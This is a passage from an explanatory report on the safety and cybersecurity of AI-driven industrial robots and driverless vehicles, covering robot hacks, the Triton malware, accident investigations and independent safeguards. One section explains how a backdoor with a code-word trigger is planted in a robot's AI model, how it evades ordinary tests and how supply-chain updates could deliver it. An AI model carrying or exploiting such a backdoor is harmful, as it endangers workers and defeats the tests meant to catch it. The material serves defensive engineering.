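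Some attacks don't need access to the factory's network. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reported two ways to take full control of a humanoid robot, one of which began over Bluetooth. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, and the manufacturer's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked. Unitree has fixed the cloud service and released new software for the robot. The researcher who found the Bluetooth attack had not checked whether the new software blocks it.

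Modern Robotics & A.I. also gives figures from a public database of robot flaws, which VicOne helped to build. Of 255 flaws in robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network, without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. The database's makers judge that 81 could have serious physical effects, though nobody has demonstrated all of them. The figures count published flaws, so they do not show what share of robots is vulnerable.

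A separate safety controller might still stop a robot after an attacker has taken over its main computer, so a determined attacker will want to disable that too. In 2017, attackers targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network to the industrial network, then to the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Their malware, Triton, altered the software in these controllers and gave the attackers complete remote control of them. An indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Triton was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal.

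Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. The safe state worked as intended, but the attackers' own programming errors triggered it. Without those errors, the malware might have gone unnoticed until a real emergency. The controller's physical key switch could also have blocked it. According to an American government advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, Triton needed the switch to be in the "PROGRAM" position.

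### The model and its training data

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model for robots and could activate it with a single code word.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. A test with 10,000 instructions shows nothing unusual if none of them contains the code word. Similarly, a detector that has learned to ignore anyone with a certain sticker on their helmet can find every person in an acceptance test where nobody wears the sticker, and still miss a worker who does.

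To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the finished model file. Few factories train their own detectors, so the attack could take place at a supplier that the factory has never dealt with directly. New versions of a detector usually reach a truck as updates. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers used a similar route for ordinary malware between 2012 and 2014, hiding a program called Havex in legitimate updates from makers of industrial control software. By this and other means, the department says, they infected more than 17,000 devices.

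### Which defence stops which attack

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Forged and altered messages, and repeated ones if the code covers a sequence number or time | False data from a camera that an attacker has deceived or taken over |
| Signed software, settings and models | Changes made after signing | Poisoned training data, or an attack on the supplier before signing |
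| Network separation | Attacks from office computers and the internet | Infected maintenance laptops and USB sticks, or an attacker within radio range |
| Access control | Changes by people without permission | Stolen or shared passwords, and insiders who have permission |
| Comparison with another kind of sensor | Patterns or light that deceive only one sensor | Changes to the settings or software that act on the result |

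Only the last of these helps against a pattern on a vest, because in that attack the camera sends a genuine image through a secure network to unaltered software.

*Signed software* carries a code that the supplier calculates with a secret key. The robot holds a public key that can check signatures but not create them, so taking a robot apart does not reveal how to sign a false update. Quarta and colleagues want the settings signed as well, which would reveal the change in the truck's deceleration. Customers also write their own robot programs, which programmers change constantly while teaching the robot a task, so the researchers suggest that each customer sign programs only for its own robots and that the robot check these signatures only in automatic mode.

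These protections all fail if the keys are not secret. ABB's encrypted settings and Unitree's cloud service both relied on keys that an outsider could obtain, so they protected against forgery little better than a checksum would.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, combines these measures. It divides a site into *zones*, groups of equipment with the same security needs, and allows data to pass between them only through defined *conduits*. Each zone has a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental or casual misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The levels describe the attacker rather than the probability of a failure, so they cannot replace a Performance Level.

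For the truck, a designer could put the laser scanner, safety controller and brakes in one zone, the camera, detector and planner in another, and the fleet server in a third. The conduit from the server would let destinations through but reject any message that changes the speed limit or the protective field. An attacker who took over the server could send trucks to the wrong aisles but could not stop them from braking for people.

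A ceiling camera that covers blind corners is harder to integrate, because its data come from outside the truck and affect the truck's speed. One solution is to allow the camera's data to slow the truck but never speed it up. A false report of an empty aisle then cannot raise the speed above what the truck's own scanner permits. Such a report can still remove the early warning about a worker behind the corner, so the truck should approach every blind corner slowly unless it receives an authenticated report that the aisle is clear.

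The FBI recommends even stricter separation for safety controllers. The controllers should be on an isolated network and in locked cabinets, and the computers used to program them should never connect to any other network. If other systems need data from the controllers, a gateway should let the data out and nothing in. The FBI also recommends an alarm whenever the key switch is in the program position, which would have warned the plant in the Middle East.

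### When safety and security get in each other's way

Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harmful event by its severity. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that security specialists use the term differently, considering who might attack and what access that person has, and counting damage to business and reputation as well as injuries.

The difference matters when a machine has two safeguards. If each fails to respond once in 10,000 times, independently of the other, both fail together once in 100 million times. But if both accept the same maintenance password, someone who steals it can switch off both at once. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards, and the figure of one in 100 million does not account for it.

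Security ratings do not show whether a flaw could injure someone. The flaw in the Universal Robots arms scored 9.8 out of 10 on a common scale, but that scale rates the effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a flaw in an office server could get the same score. To find out whether the flaw endangers anyone, a safety engineer has to check which limits on speed and force remain in place after an attacker takes over the operating system.

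Patches cause the most frequent conflict between security and safety teams. The security team wants to install them within days, while the safety team wants to keep the version it has approved. A patch can lengthen the truck's reaction time, and Gleirscher and colleagues write that people rarely consider how patches affect safety. The supplier may deliver the patch only as a finished program, so the customer cannot see what has changed. But delaying a patch is also dangerous. In June 2018, Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller that Triton had attacked, and nearly four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

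A plant can often protect a robot temporarily without changing its approved software. Universal Robots advised customers who could not update immediately to put the robot behind a firewall and to switch off the vulnerable service or, if they needed it, restrict it to trusted computers. The plant can then test the patch on one machine and remeasure its reaction time and stopping distance before updating the others.

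Access controls can be dangerous in an emergency. If an arm has trapped someone, colleagues must be able to stop it and free them without looking for a password. Anyone should therefore be able to press the emergency stop, since misuse normally only interrupts production. Restarting the machine or changing its limits can require a login. Legged robots are a difficult case because they may fall on someone when they stop. The Vision 60's open control page let strangers send the emergency stop command.

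Less obvious conflicts arise when a machine continuously checks who is using it. One industrial partner of Gleirscher and colleagues uses collaborative robots for arc welding, and the arcs could interfere with any wireless method of identifying workers. If the robot locks its controls whenever it loses contact with a worker's badge, the worker may be unable to move the arm away when they need to.

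There are several ways to assess safety and security together. The technical report IEC TR 63069 recommends setting up a security perimeter and analysing safety inside it. This keeps the safety analysis manageable but makes it depend on the perimeter staying secure, and the attackers who used Triton got through every boundary between the office and the safety controllers. Gleirscher and colleagues describe another method, in which the safety and security teams work separately but exchange results and decide on trade-offs at agreed points. Many manufacturers may lack the skills for either method, since few routinely assess how a security flaw affects safety.

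Their example of a welding cell shows what separate assessments can miss. If an operator enters the cell during work, the welding machine switches off and the robot limits its speed according to the operator's distance. Work resumes once the operator has left and confirmed a message on the control screen. This design may pass a safety analysis that considers only accidental faults, because two things have to go wrong before the welding restarts with someone inside. But an attacker who controls the software could forge both the signal that the operator has left and the confirmation, and Quarta and colleagues had already shown that such a screen can display a false state. They recommend a switch wired directly to the controller for confirming critical changes, so that nobody can give the confirmation over the network.

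## What the accident record shows

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local police investigation said that it was not an advanced robot with AI but a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets. Another official said that its sensors identify boxes, and that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands. The box probably triggered the robot. In contrast, one newspaper reported in its headline that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables, which would make his death a clear case of a detection error.

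If that is right, the sensor correctly detected a box, and a better box detector would not have saved the man. The robot could move at full force with a person in reach, and nothing in either police statement suggests that it could detect people. The man worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check this one. Cutting the power before he approached would have prevented his death, as would a sensor that stopped the arm whenever someone was within its reach.

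These statements date from the first days of the inquiry. SunStar reported that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but the press does not seem to have reported how the investigation ended. The account in the headlines has still persisted. *インシデント 599*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public collection of AI failures, relies on two newspaper articles that give this account. Software then labelled AI the main cause of the death and classified the failure as a lack of capability or robustness.

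A second death in Goseong, in September 2026, is better documented. Two workers entered the work area of a palletising robot at the food company Ottogi SF to look into a fault. According to a company disclosure reported in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), one came out and pressed the reset button, believing the other had left too. The robot restarted and trapped the second man between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later. Seoul Shinmun's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026) also describes a mistaken restart, but with the man trapped between the arm and the floor.

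At Ottogi SF, the false information came from a person. The controller treated pressing reset as confirmation that the area was clear, and it had no other source of that information. The welding cell in the previous section relied on a similar confirmation, but at Ottogi SF the confirmation was false without an attacker's involvement.

*Lockout* is the usual protection against this mistake. Everyone who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch, so nobody can turn the machine on until the last person has come out and removed theirs. The labour ministry found that nobody had applied lockout at Ottogi SF, according to *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026), a report by the regional broadcaster KNN. The dead man normally drove a forklift, and at the end of September police and the ministry were still investigating why he was inspecting a robot.

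### Deaths during repair and cleaning

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, 24 of them during maintenance. The records describe the task in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it struck the worker.

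Maintenance came up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Some of this increase may be due to better records, since later descriptions were longer and named the type of robot far more often. Each five-year period had seven to nine deaths, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to the number of robots in American plants.

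In March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell and adjusted a sensor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces a summary by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, says that the worker then had a colleague restart the three robots to check the repair. The worker watched two complete cycles, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The arm came down and pushed the worker's head onto a probe. The colleague knew that someone was close by, so sharing more information before the restart might not have helped. A fence between the worker and the moving robots would have helped, as would a sensor in each robot's area that stopped the arm when someone entered.

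The other worker, who survived, was adjusting guide rails inside a robot's cell in June 2017 when the robot began a cycle and pinned them against a conveyor. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* gives no reason for the movement. A colleague may have restarted the robot, a sensor signal may have triggered it, or it may have been running a routine cycle that nobody had interrupted. Lockout would have prevented the injury in all three cases.

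Safeguards also fail when companies remove them. Andrew Tibbott died in Yorkshire in April 2017 after trying to clean a sensor on an automated bagging line. The line had come with safety fencing and a system that cut the power if anyone stepped inside. According to *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee*, an announcement by the CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, these had been deliberately disabled or bypassed since a few weeks after the line was installed in 2015. OWHSP (2026), from Queensland's work safety prosecutor, describes a robot arm that reactivated in January 2025 and broke three of a worker's ribs. The company pleaded guilty to failing in its safety duty.

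In these cases, people repeatedly went near the robot because a sensor was dirty or badly adjusted. Machines with learned detectors may carry several cameras and lidars that all need cleaning, so a system meant to protect people can bring more of them within the machine's reach.

### The forklift that started again by itself

A 2015 death in Washington State is closer to the detection problems described in earlier sections. A driverless forklift in a water bottling plant stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* that a 45-year-old dock coordinator probably went to remove a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. He was likely bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensor covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted automatically and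 lowered the forks onto him.

The sensor correctly detected the obstruction and then its removal. The forklift moved again once the sensor field was clear, but someone under the forks could still be in danger because the field did not cover that space. The manufacturer required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstruction, so the man's safety depended on his remembering to do so. If the forklift had required a deliberate restart, it would not have moved when he forgot. Nobody saw exactly what he did, so the investigators inferred his position and purpose.

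### The Uber test car in Tempe

The most detailed record of a perception failure comes from a public road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to supervise it. Its lidar, radar and cameras were working, and the system reported no fault on that trip. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision.

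The table is based on data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
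| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

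The software predicted where an object would go from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking across the road, and either treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This failure differs from the flickering detections described in an earlier section because the software continued to detect her and only the label kept changing.

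The car still had time to stop when it first labelled her a bicycle. Based on the speeds the NTSB reported, it was then about 50 m from the point of impact. Even with Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake automatically (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up, it could have stopped in about 42 m.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the supervisor a chance to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Nothing alerted the supervisor when the delay began. When it ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision. The system was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

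Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the braking would still have built up slowly under Uber's limits. By a rough calculation, the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h if the car had braked at once under those limits. It would have been about 37 km/h with the same maximum braking but the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash.

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, a second system that did not use Uber's labels or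 its one-second delay had a good chance of saving her. After the crash, Uber found a way to run both systems together, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the delay.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the supervisor's distraction by her mobile phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the collision. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its cars' supervisors.

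### Mine trucks and lost communication

Mines in Western Australia run large driverless haul trucks that depend on radio links, and the state regulator publishes reports on incidents with them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes the clearest case of a network fault that endangered people. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped. The site sent two workers to board them and drive them away manually.

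The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the control system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. Staff believed that no truck in the area could resume driving by itself, so they deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, its zone disappeared. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward under their previous command, just as the workers were about to board. One worker climbed into the cab and took control, the other got out of the way, and neither was hurt.

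The trucks stopped when they lost communication, as the designers intended. The danger came afterwards, because a truck that was only waiting looked much like one that was safe to approach. The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the workers did not look at them, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Earlier communication problems may also have made the workers less wary. WorkSafe WA (2025) recommends safe states that people can recognise in the field, more robust networks and a risk assessment wherever staff can override safety controls. Putting a truck into a mode that it could not leave by itself, before anyone approached, would have interrupted this sequence of events even with the network down.

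A collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019 may also have involved a network fault. A driverless truck ran into a parked one at low speed, and nobody was hurt. *Not so autonomous*, a trade press report, says the collision is believed to have followed a loss of Wi-Fi coverage, but gives no source for this. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. The regulator was still discussing the investigation's outcome with the company when Fully Loaded reported on it later that year.

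WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes an accident in which a driverless truck detected a water cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. During a night shift, a control room had sent the truck round a turning loop. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground. The driver of the cart, coming the other way, did not know that the truck would turn across their path, and had minor injuries. Keeping the loop closed in the control system until someone had marked it on the ground would have kept the two vehicles apart. The cart had a display that showed the truck's route, but this was evidently not enough on its own to prevent the collision.

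Better detection would not have prevented every collision between such trucks. In March 2019, two of them lost traction on a wet road at BHP's Jimblebar mine and collided at 14 and 27 km/h. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that nobody was working nearby. A truck that plans its stops for a dry road has the same problem as the truck with the falsified deceleration in the previous section.

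None of these reports, court cases and studies attributes an injury to hacking or to a message that a network delayed, lost or corrupted. The closest case is the near miss with the two boarding workers.

### Why the record would miss such causes

Accident records are poorly suited to finding these causes. The American census of fatal work injuries has no separate code for robots, so Layne had to search the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, started with 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read the descriptions, each one to three sentences long, and kept 1,076 claims. The researchers recorded whether the robot was mobile, whether it was caged, whether it was switched on and whether the work was collaborative, but they had no category for the robot's sensor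 readings.

The records have so little detail that even their broad categories are hard to interpret. About 76% of the Ohio claims fell under collaborative applications, but the researchers counted tasks such as welding and material handling as examples, so this is not the share of injuries from robots designed to work without a fence. Another 21% of the claims concerned overexertion and similar strains, for instance from lifting robot parts. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) should be read with the same caution. It found 77 accidents in OSHA's reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mostly caused head and torso fractures or finger amputations, while the 23 with mobile robots caused leg and foot fractures. The paper does not show whether a mobile robot had detected the person it hit.

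Investigators also tend to record what the injured person did. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) attributes 237 of 369 robot accidents in South Korea to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. If a worker walked into a robot's path and its detector missed them, the accident could easily be counted in that group. A table that allowed only one cause per accident would list even the Tempe crash as driver distraction, despite the second-by-second record of changing labels.

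That record existed because Uber had stored the sensor data and could replay it. A missed detection is harder to reconstruct than a changing label, because the detector's log contains no entry for the person. Investigators need the original images, their capture times and the version of the software that processed them.

Most of the figures also predate the widespread use of learned detectors near workers. Layne's figures end in 2017, the Korean ones in 2019 and the Ohio ones in 2020. Most of Layne's 41 cases seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, and only seven involved mobile ones. If 1% of the robots in use had relied on learned detectors and had been three times as deadly as the rest, there would still have been a 29% chance that none of the 41 deaths involved a robot with a learned detector.

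## Safeguards that do not depend on the learned model

In most of the workplace deaths described in the previous section, a machine could move at full force with someone in reach, and a better person detector would have made little difference. Designers of safe machinery address this hazard with measures in a fixed order. They first remove the hazard or make it too weak to injure anyone. For example, a motor too weak to break a bone protects a worker even if nobody has noticed them. Designers then guard against whatever remains with fences or devices that stop the machine. They rely on warnings only for the rest, since a warning sign works only if the worker remembers it in time.

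*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) applies this order to a small wheeled robot on a building site. It lists lower speed and force as prevention at the source, but also includes in that group sensors with a range of 2 to 4 m and a supervisor who watches the workers. Sensors and supervisors have to detect a person before they can help, so both belong further down the order. The paper also recommends repeating the risk assessment after each change, because a protective measure can create a new danger. For example, a fence along a truck's route can leave anyone who gets inside with no room to move out of the truck's way.

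### Limits on speed, force and energy

The kinetic energy of a moving truck grows with the square of its speed. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* gives the example of a 3,000-pound (1,360 kg) vehicle, which carries about 1,530 joules at 1.5 m/s and 61 joules at 0.3 m/s. Late information is also less dangerous at low speed. At 0.3 m/s, the truck in the earlier examples needs a separation distance of about 0.57 m instead of 1.685 m, and each further 100 milliseconds of delay adds 0.19 m instead of 0.31 m.

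Low speed does not protect someone pinned against a wall, because a slow truck keeps pushing until something stops it. The designer therefore also has to limit the force, or fit a pressure-sensitive bumper that stops the drive on contact. Engineers call this approach *power and force limiting* in robot arms. It permits contact but keeps the force low, whereas speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact.

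A force limit can protect people from a robot's arm but not from a knife in its gripper. EHS Today reports that in 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. Keeping such cans away from the robot would have removed the hazard, which no person detector could have done.

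The learned software must not be able to raise the limits. If the maximum speed is only a number in the planner, a programming error or an attacker can change it. A small motor cannot exceed its limit, whatever the software commands. If the machine sometimes has to go faster, a separate safety controller can measure its speed and cut the power when the speed is too high.

### Fences and laser scanners

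A fence works without information about where people are, so bad information cannot weaken it. Its weak point is the gate. A switch can stop the machine when the gate opens, but the company in the Yorkshire case bypassed such a system for more than a year. Fences also slow production. InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон людей і роботів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that entering a fenced robot's area usually means a full stop and a restart, which can take up to ten minutes. Separate routes for trucks and pedestrians avoid these stops, but they take up floor space and usually have to cross somewhere.

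A *safety laser scanner* monitors a boundary in place of a fence. It measures distances by using a rotating mirror to sweep pulses of light across a flat plane, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, an article by the manufacturer SICK. An engineer defines a protective field in that plane. The scanner triggers a stop when anything appears in the field, whether a leg or a pallet, so it doesn't have to recognise people.

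The scanner's stop signal goes to the brakes directly or through a safety controller, and the planner cannot cancel it. Suppose the learned detector misses a worker in an aisle and the planner sends the truck into the aisle at 1.5 m/s. When the worker's leg enters the scanner's field 1.685 m away, the scanner switches off its output and the brakes engage. A cut cable or a loss of power also stops the truck, as with a light curtain.

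The table shows whether each safeguard still protects a worker when the learned system's information fails.

| Failure | Motor too weak to injure | Fence with a monitored gate | Scanner wired to the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection | Yes | Yes | Yes, if part of the person is in the scanning plane |
| Network fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overloaded computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | Yes | Yes, unless someone disables the gate switch | Only if the attacker cannot blind the scanner, change its settings or switch it off |

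The scanner may depend on the truck's main computer to report the truck's speed. A fast truck needs a longer protective field than a slow one, so many scanners switch fields as the speed changes. If the main computer reports too low a speed, the scanner uses too short a field. *How AGV protective fields influence productivity* describes a better arrangement, in which encoders that measure the truck's motion connect to the scanner.

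The truck also has to switch off its scanner in some places. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists transfer points, gates and narrow rack aisles, where the scanner would otherwise detect the surroundings and stop the truck. If learned software decides when the truck has reached such a place, an error in the estimated position could switch off the scanner in an open hall. The standards ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13849-1 therefore require the truck to determine its position in these places with Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

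### Outside the scanning plane

A SICK scanner manual, reproduced by ManualsHive, tells installers to keep the scanning plane no more than 200 mm above the floor so that the scanner detects people who are lying down. German guidance for conveyor systems, *Exceptional features in the design of conveyors using laser scanners*, tells installers to check this with a tube 200 mm in diameter.

Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* notes that robots with such a low sensing plane can miss overhead obstacles, low-lying hazards and people who are not upright. The man in Washington State who died under a forklift's raised forks was also outside the sensor field. The sensor would miss a worker who leans into the aisle from a raised platform, because the worker's legs are not in the plane.

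An overhanging load reduces the distance available for stopping, and the scanner does not detect the change. Suppose the truck carries boards that stick out 0.5 m in front, above the scanner's plane. When a walking worker enters the field 1.685 m from the truck, the boards are only 1.185 m away, and they hit the worker at about 0.49 m/s. Another part of the German guidance, *Laser scanner*, requires a transfer car to stop before any of its solid parts reach a person. For the load to stop in time as well, the designer has to lengthen the field by the longest overhang the truck will carry.

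People can also lean over the detection plane of a stationary scanner. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the extra distance needed for this as 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the plane, with a minimum of 850 mm. A plane at a height of 150 mm therefore needs an extra 1,140 mm. One at 900 mm needs only 850 mm, but people can crawl under it.

Even within the plane, a scanner cannot detect anyone behind an obstacle. The Robot Report says machine builders often choose the scanner's position last, find blind spots everywhere and then have to add more scanners. It recommends two scanners on the corners of a truck. SICK warns that a person may also go undetected in a gap between the protective field and a wall, so if the gap is large enough to stand in, a clear field does not mean that the area is empty. It suggests closing the gap with plates or a fence. The German guidance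 allows a restart only after someone has found and removed the cause of the stop and confirmed this by hand.

Newer sensors cover more than one plane. In *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Begg (2026) reported in June that an ultrasonic sensor that can detect people and obstacles at any height had received safety certification. According to InternetUA, the American company Sensory Robotics received Performance Level d certification the same month for a system that combines 3D vision with other sensors. Both products make fences easier to replace and reduce the scanner's blind spots, but an ultrasonic sensor still cannot distinguish a person from a pallet.

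### Predicting the closest approach

Conventional protection often slows a machine more than necessary. The standard speed rule for robot arms assumes that a person is always walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The rule allows 0.56 m/s when a person is 1 m away, with the settings used for a UR10e arm in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). If that person were known to be standing still, the same formula would allow 1.60 m/s.

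Parma and colleagues built a filter that uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant and that the robot arm keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 s, then brakes to a stop. It then calculates the smallest distance between the person and the arm during the stop, which may occur before the arm is still. The controller searches for movements that keep this distance above 0.25 m, and the closer the distance gets to that limit, the more slowly the controller lets it shrink. It repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

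They compared three controllers in simulations lasting 15,000 seconds each, using the same recording of human movement.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed relative to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed rule | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Prediction, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% | not measured |
| Prediction, slows down and stays near the path | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 |

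The controller in the last row strayed 1.4 cm from the path on average, 63% less than the controller that was free to leave the path. On the real arm, the errors were 1.1 and 2.3 cm. Staying near the path also matters for safety, because an arm that swerves away from one person may hit someone else or a piece of equipment.

The gain over the standard rule is less clear than it looks. An arm that runs at 0.81 of its planned speed instead of 0.15 should complete about five times as many laps, but the table shows 19 times as many, and Parma and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

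Parma and colleagues conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but in their test on the real arm, the predicted distance was at times below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person's movement had changed faster than the arm could reverse. They suggest a larger minimum distance, which would lose some of the speed gained.

In about one control cycle in 250,000, the computer did not finish the calculation within the 2 milliseconds allowed, and the controller repeated the previous command. A single repeat hardly moves the arm, but repeating the command would be dangerous if the computer hung. The filter gets the person's position from a camera and skeleton-tracking software, with a radar-based sensor as a check. It can make an arm more productive, but it has no distance to use for a person the tracking misses, so a conventional safeguard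 still has to stop the arm in that case.

### Combining two detectors

Adding a second detector also reduces dependence on a single learned one. Suppose each detector misses 1% of the people present and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If their errors are independent and the machine stops when either detects someone, it misses only the people both detectors miss, which is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But it also stops when either raises a false alarm, so the false alarm rate in empty scenes rises to 1.99%.

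Doctors face the same choice when they combine two medical tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* calls the rule "believe the positive" if one positive result is enough and "believe the negative" if both tests must be positive. The table also includes a majority vote of three detectors. In the last column, a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects every detector.

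| Machine stops if | Missed people | False alarms | Missed people with shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector reports someone | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% |
| Both of two do | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The shared causes make the pair in the second row miss eleven times as often. A worker behind a steel cabinet may be invisible to both detectors, and more detectors looking from the same place would not help. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that test manufacturers typically don't report such dependencies, and a buyer of two detectors may not be told about them either. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of sheep tests, gives the correct formula, which adds a covariance term for the errors the tests share.

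Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, measured how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both networks always fail together. Pairs of networks trained on the same data to read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71. Different designs hardly changed this, but separate training data lowered it to about 0.58. If two detectors each missed 1% of people and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would still miss the same person about 0.6% of the time.

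These were small networks and easy tasks, so 0.6 is not an estimate for modern person detectors. But newer work supports the same conclusion. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined detectors on images from a driving simulator. One model was correct on 80.6% of objects, counting both those it should have found and those it reported. With five different models, at least one was correct in 95.6% of cases, but all five were correct in only 62.8%. If all five had the first model's error rate and erred independently, they would all be wrong in about 0.03% of cases. The actual figure was 4.4%.

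The results also show that a second detector should differ from the first, even if it is weaker. Pairs of similar models from the YOLO family reached about 85%. The best pair reached 92.9% and combined FCOS with SSD, which scored lowest of the five models when tested alone.

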